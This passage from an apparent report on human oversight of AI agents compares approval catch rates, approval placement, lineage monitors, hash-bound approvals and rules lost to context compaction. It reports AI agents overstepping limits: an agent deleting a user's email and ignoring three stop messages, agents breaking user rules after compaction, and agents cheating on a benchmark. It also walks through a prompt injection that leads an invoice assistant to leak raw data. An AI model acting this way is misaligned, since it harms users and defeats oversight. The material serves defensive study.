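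It is less clear why people in this group approved more of the prompts they saw. Those who had written "never" received no prompt for that category, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even if all 31 automatic blocks count as refusals, 60% of the overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% when people had to review every action.

Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. The gap between standing rules and approving every action remained among the 94 originally randomised participants, but only 16 of them used standing rules. The gap between standing rules and automated review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

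Not every approval of overreach was a mistake. A participant might have been glad of the $12 travel insurance, for example. When participants approved every action themselves, 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The study therefore measures how often people keep an agent to its assigned task, which is not quite the same as how often they stop an action they would regret.

### Why measured catch rates differ so much

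In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The participants in Yan's study stopped a larger share even though overreach such as an unrequested lounge pass is surely less alarming than a clearly dangerous command. Such tests differ in at least four ways that affect the result.

Seven of the 18 requests in Yan's study were harmful, but only one in each of Anthropic's sessions was. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were harmful, and people caught 45.0% of the harmful ones with a plain prompt and 75.8% with the best one. Someone who has just refused one request has a reason to examine the next, but in ordinary work a user may approve hundreds of safe requests before a harmful one appears.

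The number of prompts matters too, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the effect can be large. Its testers caught the dangerous command less than a third as often when it came late as when it came early. Some of them had seen more than 50 prompts before the command, whereas Yan's participants saw at most 18 in total. A short study also cannot show what happens after weeks of use.

Whether people can recognise the harm depends on how the approval prompt is worded. Yan described actions in plain language, such as reading the user's private messages. Coding agents usually show a command, whose effect can be hard to see. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of damaged files in which the approval prompt had been uninformative. In one, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but executes whatever code that file contains.

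People catch more harmful actions when supervision is their main job. Yan told participants to decide as though they were supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, and participants in the study by Li, Dai and colleagues were trying to complete a task such as choosing a candidate. Prompts interrupted both groups, and approving them was the quickest way to get back to work.

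The studies differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes. A long coding session resembles Anthropic's test more closely than Yan's, because harmful requests are rare and the user is busy with something else. A clerk whose only job is to check outgoing payments may do better than 13.6%, especially if each prompt states the amount and the payee.

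An automated reviewer's catch rate also depends on the test. Anthropic's reviewer caught about 83% of real overreach and 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers. After Anthropic strengthened it, the reviewer caught 93% of artificial attacks from an outside evaluator.

### Ten harmful requests among 10,000

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests for permission, of which 10 are harmful. If $N$ is the number of requests, $q$ the harmful share and $c$ the catch rate, the expected number of harmful actions that go ahead is

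$$M = Nq(1 - c)$$

With $N = 10{,}000$ and $q = 0.001$, a catch rate of 13.6% gives $M = 8.6$ and a catch rate of 89% gives $M = 1.1$.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (13.6%) | 1.4 | 8.6 | about 299 |
| Automated reviewer (89%) | 8.9 | 1.1 | about 40 |

The last column assumes that people refuse 3% of all requests, as Claude Code users do, and that the automated reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Many of the 299 refusals may have nothing to do with safety, since a user might prefer a different command.

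The main assumption is that catch rates from a test carry over to deployment. The automated reviewer's two rates also came from different sets of commands at different times. If people caught 59.6% of harmful requests, as in Yan's study, about 4 of the 10 harmful actions would go ahead. If the automated reviewer caught only 83%, 1.7 would go ahead. With both of these rates, the automated reviewer would still do better, but its advantage would shrink from 7.5 harmful actions to about 2.3.

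Even at an 89% catch rate, the automated reviewer has only about a 31% chance ($0.89^{10}$) of stopping all ten harmful actions, assuming each decision is independent. The decisions may not be independent, because an attacker who finds one command that gets through can use it again. If a single action could ruin the company, capability limits still have to prevent the agent from taking it.

Reviewing by hand also takes time. Participants who approved every action in Yan's study spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, a person would need about 22 hours to review 10,000 requests, and at a catch rate of 13.6% would stop one or two harmful actions. The automated reviewer is the better choice for most of these requests, as long as its catch rate in the company's own work is anywhere near its rate in the test.

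*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it notices them. Anthropic used much the same method in its test when it replaced the text of a prompt. To measure how often its own reviewers stop harmful actions, a company could show them harmful requests that cannot run and record how many they refuse. The tests would have to be rare, because reviewers who see them often will start looking for them and perform better than they would in ordinary work.

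## Where to put approval steps and what to show the reviewer

The more often an agent asks for approval, the more harmful requests the reviewer is likely to miss, so a builder has to choose carefully where the agent should ask. The reviewer also needs enough information to recognise harm, and reading it takes time. A reviewer can spend half a minute on each of ten requests a day, but not on each of a thousand.

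### Four places to ask

In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined asked a person to approve actions while the agent was running. Most asked about one command or tool call at a time. This lets the reviewer see the actual command and stop a mistake before the agent builds on it. But a routine coding job, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of prompts, each showing one action without the ones that led to it.

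Approving a whole plan takes one decision and lets the reviewer consider the combined effect of its steps. The coding agent Devin asks a person to approve its plan and later the finished code change. The later check matters because a plan leaves out facts that nobody knows yet. A reviewer who approves the step "email report.csv to the auditor" in the invoice plan can't check what report.csv contains, because the file doesn't exist yet. Approving a branching plan also means accepting every path through it. An open-ended agent has no complete plan to approve.

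Another option is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when an action would reach outside it. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot do this. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But nobody reviews what happens inside the sandbox, including changes to a file that the agent will later send out.

The builder can also require approval only before actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment or an email to another company. Reviewers can then focus on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. However, the software has to recognise these actions, which is easy for a payment tool but hard for a shell command. Wang and colleagues describe a research system, RTBAS, that estimates the risk of each action and requests approval only for risky ones. Its designers reported that it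 prevented every targeted attack in their tests, with a 2% loss of usefulness. None of the 21 products had adopted this kind of screening.

The invoice assistant could combine the last two approaches. It can read invoices, add up totals and write files inside a sandbox without asking, because the user can discard a bad file. It should ask before it emails the auditor.

### How many checks save time

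If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without an error 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$) and thirty steps only 21% of the time. A user who checks only at the end will often have to redo work.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise existing agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, they usually searched the record from the beginning for the first bad step. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

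The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. The expected time to finish the task is

$$T(i,j) = c_j + P_{ij}V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\bigl[D_{im} + f_m + R_{mj} + V(m-1)\bigr]$$

Here $c_j$ is the time the check takes, $P_{ij}$ is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right, and $Q_{im}$ is the probability that step $m$ is the first wrong one. If there is an error, the user spends $D_{im}$ finding it and $f_m$ explaining the correction, and the agent spends $R_{mj}$ redoing steps $m$ to $j$. $V(k)$ is the shortest expected time remaining once the user has confirmed step $k$. Software works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints that give the shortest total expected time.

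For example, suppose a task has two steps, and that running a check, inspecting a step, correcting a mistake and redoing a step each take one minute. If the agent gets each step right 85% of the time, the formula gives 2.7 minutes for a single check at the end and 3.4 minutes for a check after each step. At 50% accuracy, it gives 10.5 minutes for the single check and 10 minutes for a check after each step. Less reliable agents need more frequent checks, and so do tasks in which finding mistakes or redoing steps takes longer.

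Zhou and colleagues tested the model by having 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's schedule of checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. The researchers set the agents' errors in advance and did not compare the schedule with a check after every step.

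The model minimises time and assumes that the user can tell right from wrong results and that the agent can redo a bad step. It also has the user check steps after the agent has carried them out, which is too late for an email. The model could therefore schedule checks on the invoice assistant's calculations, but the email needs approval before it is sent, even if the agent is nearly always right.

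### Approval steps in published workflows

Few published workflows include a human step between the model and its actions on outside services. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) studied 6,003 public workflows that used a language model. The workflows came from n8n, a platform on which users automate tasks by connecting blocks on a screen. They traced the routes from each model to actions on outside services, such as sending an email or updating a database.

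| Route from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through program logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Through a person | 167 | 2.78% |
| No such route found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model that the software could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows in which the model's output could reach an outside action, 167 (3.9%) had at least one route that passed through a person. The true share could be lower, because some of the 167 may also have unguarded routes. It could also be higher, because Tang and colleagues accepted only explicit signs of approval and may have missed some. Many public workflows are templates or demonstrations, and companies may add an approval step before using them.

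One of the templates sends a model's draft to a reviewer by email or Slack. It has separate branches for approval, rejection and no reply. The no-reply branch, which builders can easily forget, passes the request to a manager. Another template extracts amounts from supplier invoices, uses ordinary software to look for duplicates and compare the amounts with a database, and sends only ambiguous invoices to a person. The software can find a duplicate or a malformed amount, but it does not compare the extracted amounts with the original invoice, so the template could still record a plausible but wrong amount.

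In the European Union, the AI Act's *Article 14* will require builders of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. After a delay agreed in 2026, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. An invoice assistant may well fall outside both groups. For systems in either group, the word "effectively" suggests that an approval prompt that people accept by reflex would not be enough.

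### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

Even a well-placed approval step can fail if the reviewer sees only the pending action. Hossain and colleagues show why with the invoice job. The rule is still that the auditor may receive "summary totals only", but the assistant is now an open-ended agent.

1. It reads the invoices and the ledger.
2. It opens a note from a supplier that contains an injected instruction.
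3. Following the instruction, it copies raw invoice rows into report.csv.
4. It asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

A reviewer who sees only the fourth step has no reason to refuse it, because the assistant is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is an ordinary name for a report. But if the email goes out, the auditor receives what the user wanted to withhold.

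This is a cumulative violation, in which an action that looks permitted on its own completes a forbidden result. The reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the attachment, the rows copied into it and the user's original rule. A local violation is visible in the call itself, as when the agent tries to email a stranger. Overreach can also lead to a cumulative violation without any attacker.

Ordinary access rules miss cumulative violations because they consider each action separately. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take in the whole path so far. Each rule is a function

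$$\pi_j(A,\, P_i,\, s^*,\, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is the list of steps it has completed, $s^*$ is the action it proposes and $\Sigma$ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would break rule $j$. An access list uses only $A$ and the type of action, so it gives the same answer whatever the agent did earlier.

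One of the framework's example rules blocks any external action by a high-risk agent unless the path already includes a person's approval. Another gives an external message a higher score if the agent has read more sensitive data. A third, which needs the shared record, is for a bank that must keep its advisers and traders apart. It stops an agent that has seen one side's data from working with the other side, even if the data arrived through a second agent. Human approval is one step that a rule can require, and the rule also specifies when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer.

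Delegation raises a related problem, since an agent might avoid an approval step by passing the job to an agent that has none. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) closes this gap by combining the requirements of every agent in the chain:

$$h_\pi = h_1 \lor h_2 \lor \dots \lor h_n$$

If any agent $k$ in the chain needs approval for the action ($h_k$ is true), the whole chain needs it. The chain can use only the tools that all its agents are allowed to use.

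Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework without experiments. Some of their rules would be too coarse for the invoice job, in which the assistant has to read sensitive invoices and then email an outsider every month. A rule based on the most sensitive data the assistant has read would give the same score to a file of totals and a file of raw rows, so the rule needs to take into account what went into the attachment.

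### Tracking what went into a file

Lineage tracking means recording which sources each file or value came from, as CaMeL's tags do. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this outside the agent, using a record of the agent's tool calls rather than the agent's own account of them. Such accounts can be wrong. In a case Zhou and colleagues observed, an agent's activity list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

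Whenever the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the monitor gives the file all of their sources:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

The monitor lists every input as a possible source so that it doesn't miss a sensitive one, though the file may not contain something from each. The list alone can't distinguish a file of totals from a file of raw rows, since both come from the invoices. The monitor therefore also records how one item led to another, for example whether the agent copied or derived it.

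Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the action's combined effect and compares it with the user's rule. It returns one of three verdicts:

- Allowed, if the records are complete and the effect breaks no rule.
- Violation, if the records show that the effect would break a rule.
- Unknown, if the records are too incomplete to decide.

In the invoice example, the assistant copied raw rows into report.csv, according to the records, so sending the file is a violation. If the assistant had built report.csv with a program whose actions the monitor could not observe, the verdict would be "unknown". A monitor with only two verdicts would have to treat missing evidence as proof of safety or of harm.

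### What helped reviewers decide

Hossain and colleagues used these records in an approval screen they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original rule verbatim, the exact pending action and the combined effect in plain words. For the invoice job, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. Each claim links to the recorded events behind it, and the reviewer decides whether the action breaks the rule.

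They compared this screen with three others in a study of 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to judge six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
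| The user's rule and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged in the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of arranging those facts in a ledger is much less certain. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with a complete log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Because that interval includes zero, the study does not establish that the ledger leads to safer decisions.

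The ledger also did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests of this kind with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. These groups are small, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis.

The time per decision affects where a builder can use such a screen. At 33 seconds each, 10,000 decisions would take about 92 hours. A company can spend 33 seconds on each email to an outsider, but probably not on every command an agent runs. Wang and colleagues found that current products use their most informative displays, such as plans and side-by-side changes to a file, for the rarer kinds of approval, while the common prompt for a single command often shows only one line.

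### The same monitor as an automatic gate

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model did 120 runs with an attack and 120 harmless runs. The monitor blocked every action with a verdict of "violation" or "unknown".

| Model | Gate | Attack runs with an unsafe effect | Harmless runs completed |
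|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented nearly nine in ten of the unsafe effects, while each model completed four fewer harmless runs. Keeping that loss small depended on good records. When the researchers removed some of the records, the monitor identified only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. Unsafe runs with Llama rose only from 6 to 8, because the gate also blocked unknown cases, but the share of harmless runs completed dropped to 76.7%. Real companies use many tools that report only part of what they do, so this result may be closer to practice than those in the table.

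In tests without the links between files, the monitor identified 60.0% of cumulative violations instead of 86.2%. Without the user's rule, it identified 37.5% and raised more than twice as many false alarms. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the particular user forbade. A set of attacks designed to avoid the monitor doubled the number of unsafe runs to 12, and an attacker who could keep adapting might succeed more often.

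Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a request to a person when the monitor returns "unknown", and stating which evidence is missing. In a separate test with complete records, the monitor returned "unknown" for only 8 of 240 requests, so reviewers would have had few to examine. With incomplete records, they would have many more, and no review screen could show them the missing facts.

### Tying an approval to one exact effect

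Suppose the reviewer opens report.csv, sees only totals and approves the email. If the assistant then adds the raw rows to the file before sending the email, the review has failed to protect that data. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already work this way. A payer's confirmation code is valid for one amount and one payee, and changing either cancels it.

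In four of the eight agent systems that Kodathala and colleagues could measure, the action could still change after approval. Attackers can also make approval prompts misleading or flood the reviewer with them, so the approval process itself needs protection.

A simple remedy is to save the complete call when the agent asks for approval and run that saved copy once it is approved. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes this, and lets the agent work on other tasks while it waits. Saving the call fixes the tool and its arguments, but it may not protect a file that the call refers to only by name. If the agent rewrites report.csv while it waits, the unchanged call "send report.csv to the auditor" could send different contents.

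*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore ties each approval to both the call and the state of the world. If the target, a value, the file's revision or the surrounding state changes, the approval lapses. Each approval also works only once. The system marks it as used before the action begins, so the agent cannot reuse it to send a second email.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, extend this to the evidence and the rules behind a decision. Their system saves what the reviewer saw, together with the version of the company's policy in force and a hash of the approved file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different code. Just before an irreversible action, a separate program called the commit adapter checks four conditions:

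1. The path that the agent took includes the approval step required for that path.
2. The reviewer decided under the policy version and the earlier records that apply to this run.
3. The file or other item in the pending action has the hash that the reviewer approved.
4. If the approval comes from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, the conditions for using it hold.

If any condition fails, the adapter refuses the action. Adding a row to report.csv would change its hash and cancel the approval. So would a legitimate correction to a single total, and the reviewer would have to review the file again. The second condition covers policy changes. If the company starts a new run under a stricter rule about what auditors may see, an approval given under the old rule no longer counts.

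The adapter has to hold the only credential for the action. If the assistant also has the password to the email account, it can send the message without the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands that can access the user's own credentials. Their guarantee does not apply to such tools until someone moves those credentials where the tools can't access them.

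If the four conditions hold, somebody approved this file on this evidence and under this policy, but the decision could still be wrong. For example, if the reviewer overlooks a raw row in report.csv, the adapter will allow the email anyway.

### When a past approval still counts

Asking reviewers to settle the same question twice uses up their attention. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the system reuse a decision if the policy version is the same, the context matches the earlier one after software removes irrelevant differences, and the original reviewer still has the authority to approve. The system then writes a new record for the current action that points back to the original decision. A reused approval cannot be the basis for another, so errors do not pass from copy to copy.

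Approval under the three tests is much narrower than a standing rule. A user who clicks "always allow" for emails to the auditor approves sending next month's report before it is written. Under the three tests, that report would need a new decision because its contents differ.

The researchers replayed 271,035 past decisions to see how often reusing an earlier answer would have saved a review, and how often that answer would have differed from the one the person actually gave.

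| Type of decision | Reviews avoided | Decisions that differed, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Machine translations | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The replay could not include the third test because the public records did not show what authority reviewers had. Also, a different answer is not always a mistake, since a writer may accept a phrase one day and reject it the next.

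Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers defined the same context. For code, the context included the change itself and the results of automatic checks. For writing suggestions, it included the preceding text and the type of prompt but not the suggestion, so the system could reuse an approval for words the writer had never seen. The invoice assistant would make the same error if it matched only the auditor's address and the file name report.csv.

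A further rule that skipped review for short, low-risk translations avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but about 63% of those decisions differed from what people had done. The rule checked length, structure and required terms, while people often changed awkward phrasing that met all three requirements. A similar rule for code, which skipped changes that affected only documentation, raised the share of avoided reviews to 8.5%, and about 0.1% of all decisions differed from people's. The documentation rule did better because software can reliably identify which files a change affects.

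## Keeping rules in force when the agent's history is summarised

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting mail without asking. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes.

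Yue blames compaction. Her real inbox was too large for the model's context, so the harness replaced the older history with a summary, which by her account left out the instruction to wait. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly" did this, and cites a single press report.

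Compaction may not be the whole explanation, because it cannot easily account for why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". That answer is weak evidence that the rule was still in its context during the deletions, because her question had just repeated it.

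Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could produce such behaviour. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails, nearly the same instruction as Yue's and the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 20 runs, the agent deleted nothing before its history passed 100,000 tokens and the harness compacted that history. The researchers then continued each run five times with prompts such as "Keep going", none of which gave permission to delete. The agent deleted mail in 30 of these 100 continuations. In one, the summary had misstated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

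The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 continuations started from only 20 summaries, but they make Yue's explanation plausible.

### How a summary loses a rule

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that most harnesses compact the history when the context is 90% to 95% full. The usual compaction method has four steps.

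1. After each of the model's turns, the harness counts the tokens in the history $H$. It starts compaction when $\ell(H) \ge \alpha L_{\max}$, where $\ell(H)$ is the count, $L_{\max}$ is the model's limit and $\alpha$ is the share that the builder has chosen.
2. The harness sends $H$ to a model, usually the one that runs the agent, and asks for a summary.
3. It discards $H$ and starts a new context with the system message, the summary $C(H)$ and an instruction to continue. The system message is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation.
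4. The agent chooses its next tool call from the new context. When that context fills up, the harness compacts it too, so the second summary draws on the first.

If the first summary omits a rule, all later summaries will usually omit it too, unless someone restates the rule or the agent finds it in a file.

The request in the second step helps explain the omission. Anthropic's standard prompt asks the model to write down anything that would help it continue, such as the current state and the next steps. An email agent needs to know which messages it has already read to continue, but it can continue without knowing that it must wait for permission. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write summaries to help them continue the task, and that a rule is needed only to continue it correctly.

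Limited space in the summary makes the problem worse. In one of the configurations that Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured, gpt-oss-120b's summary grew by only about a quarter, from 672 to 857 tokens, when the history grew tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. In sessions with tools, the best open-model configuration kept about 90% of users' rules at the shorter history length and 36% at the longer one.

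### What agents do once the rule is gone

An agent may behave well without being told to, so losing a rule does not always lead to a violation. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often it does. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does a stretch of routine work, and finally receives a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect but never carries it out. The damage from compaction is

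$$\Delta = v(M, [C(H);\, r]) - v(M, [H;\, r])$$

where $v$ is the probability that model $M$ breaks the rule on request $r$, first with the summary and then with the full history.

Chen ran seven models on nine tasks, three times each, under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Each condition has 189 episodes, 27 for each model.

| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
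|---|---|
| Nobody gave the agent the rule | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| Rule in the history, then compaction | 30% |

After compaction, the rate of rule-breaking ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek's rate was higher than when it had never received the rule (37%), but with 27 episodes in each condition the difference could be due to chance. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden step look like a normal part of the job.

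To link the violations to the missing rule, Chen had another model judge whether each summary still contained the rule, for five of the seven models. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary had dropped it, and in none of the 90 where the summary had kept it. The judging was imprecise, since different judges agreed only 62% to 83% of the time. A smaller test with GLM-5.1 gives firmer evidence that dropping the rule caused the violations. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when Chen removed it from the summary, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary.

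Chen's headline figure of 30% comes from a setting that required very short summaries. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. However, Chen's sessions were also short. The long, uncompacted history in the GLM-5.1 test was only 5,900 tokens, whereas a working agent may have to fit 100,000 tokens or more into a summary of a few hundred words.

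### The model that writes the summary

The agent and the summariser can be different models, so Chen tested every combination of three models in the two roles. The table shows how often the agent broke a company rule, with 15 sessions in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

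GLM looked safe in the main test because it wrote summaries that kept the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half the sessions. The choice of summariser affected violations more than the choice of agent, but both mattered. Average violation rates range from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure therefore goes a little too far.

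A builder who switches to a more careful agent model may therefore gain little if the old model still writes the summaries, or if a smaller model writes them to save money. The builder should test the agent model together with the model that will write its summaries.

### Company rules and norms the model already holds

Five of Chen's nine tasks use rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four concern harms that models learn to avoid in training, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points on the first group and by 6 on the second. It made no difference when the agent was asked to disclose a social security number or switch off audit logging.

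A model often refuses requests involving well-known harms even without being told to, so it can lose a written rule against them with no visible change in behaviour. But its training provides no basis for inferring that one company's auditor may receive "summary totals only", since sending invoices to an auditor is ordinarily helpful. A safety test that covers only well-known harms would therefore reveal little wrong with the invoice assistant after compaction, even if the assistant had lost the rule about the auditor.

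### How many rules survive a long session

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a larger test, ConPACT, first published in August 2026. They wrote 15 rules that a user might state once and expect to apply for the rest of a session, such as "draft emails but let me send them" or "use metric units". They added each rule to the first user message of long histories, compacted the histories and had a model judge whether the compacted version still contained the rule. On average, 17% of the rules remained.

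The average covers eight methods of compaction, five of which are shown in the table. Two of the eight do not write a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost almost every rule. The other six kept about 23% of the rules on average, but differed greatly. The histories were 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model.

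| Method | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

OpenClaw's prompt requires a section headed "Constraints & Preferences", which helped in the first two settings and failed in the third. The chat histories are a hard case because the researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as expired. But the researchers also tested 126 rules that people had written in real reports of software problems, using the coding sessions that dealt with those reports. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules.

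In an October 2026 study, Salle and colleagues used stronger models and let the histories grow naturally. In one of their benchmarks, the agent must rebuild a program from a copy that it can run but not read. The task sets three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not access the internet, and must produce an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the prompt asked for constraints "that should persist".

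GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. These differences probably explain part of the rise in omissions between the first and tenth summaries, because the two GPT models summarised their history far more often than Claude and so produced most of the late summaries.

Task performance mostly held up. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted the history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.38 on one benchmark at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agent's files. An agent that forgets its progress can check the code it has written, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A builder who watches only the completion rate will therefore not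 notice that the rules are gone.

The agents that cheated in these runs had begun before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not start the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the omissions, since a model in the middle of a forbidden action has little incentive to restate the rule against it. Chen's test with the restored rule is better evidence that a missing rule changes behaviour.

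Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents and found a much higher survival rate. The next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had set. The losses fell unevenly:

| Type of constraint | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

The 81% and ConPACT's 17% measure different things. The 81% comes from real Claude Code sessions, where the judge counted a constraint as kept if a reader of the summary would still follow it. ConPACT used mostly small open models, placed each rule at the very start and counted it as kept only if the summary stated it. For a current coding agent, 81% is probably the better estimate of how often an average constraint is kept. But the constraints that keep an agent within bounds are mainly of the last two types, and the summaries lost more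 than a third of those.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to preserve every rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence saying this to Anthropic's prompt and tried it on the chat histories. The share of rules that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with the open model Qwen3. Users can also help a little. Putting "This is an important constraint" before a rule raised its survival rate from 24.4% to 38.3% in one configuration, and repeating a rule helped up to about 30 repetitions. None of these measures makes rules survive reliably.

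A better approach is to put the rule in a part of the context that compaction does not change. Chen placed the same rules in four parts of the context and measured how much compaction raised violations for each.

| Where the rule stood | Rise in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |
| Entry loaded from memory | 45 points |
| Instruction typed by the user | 50 points |

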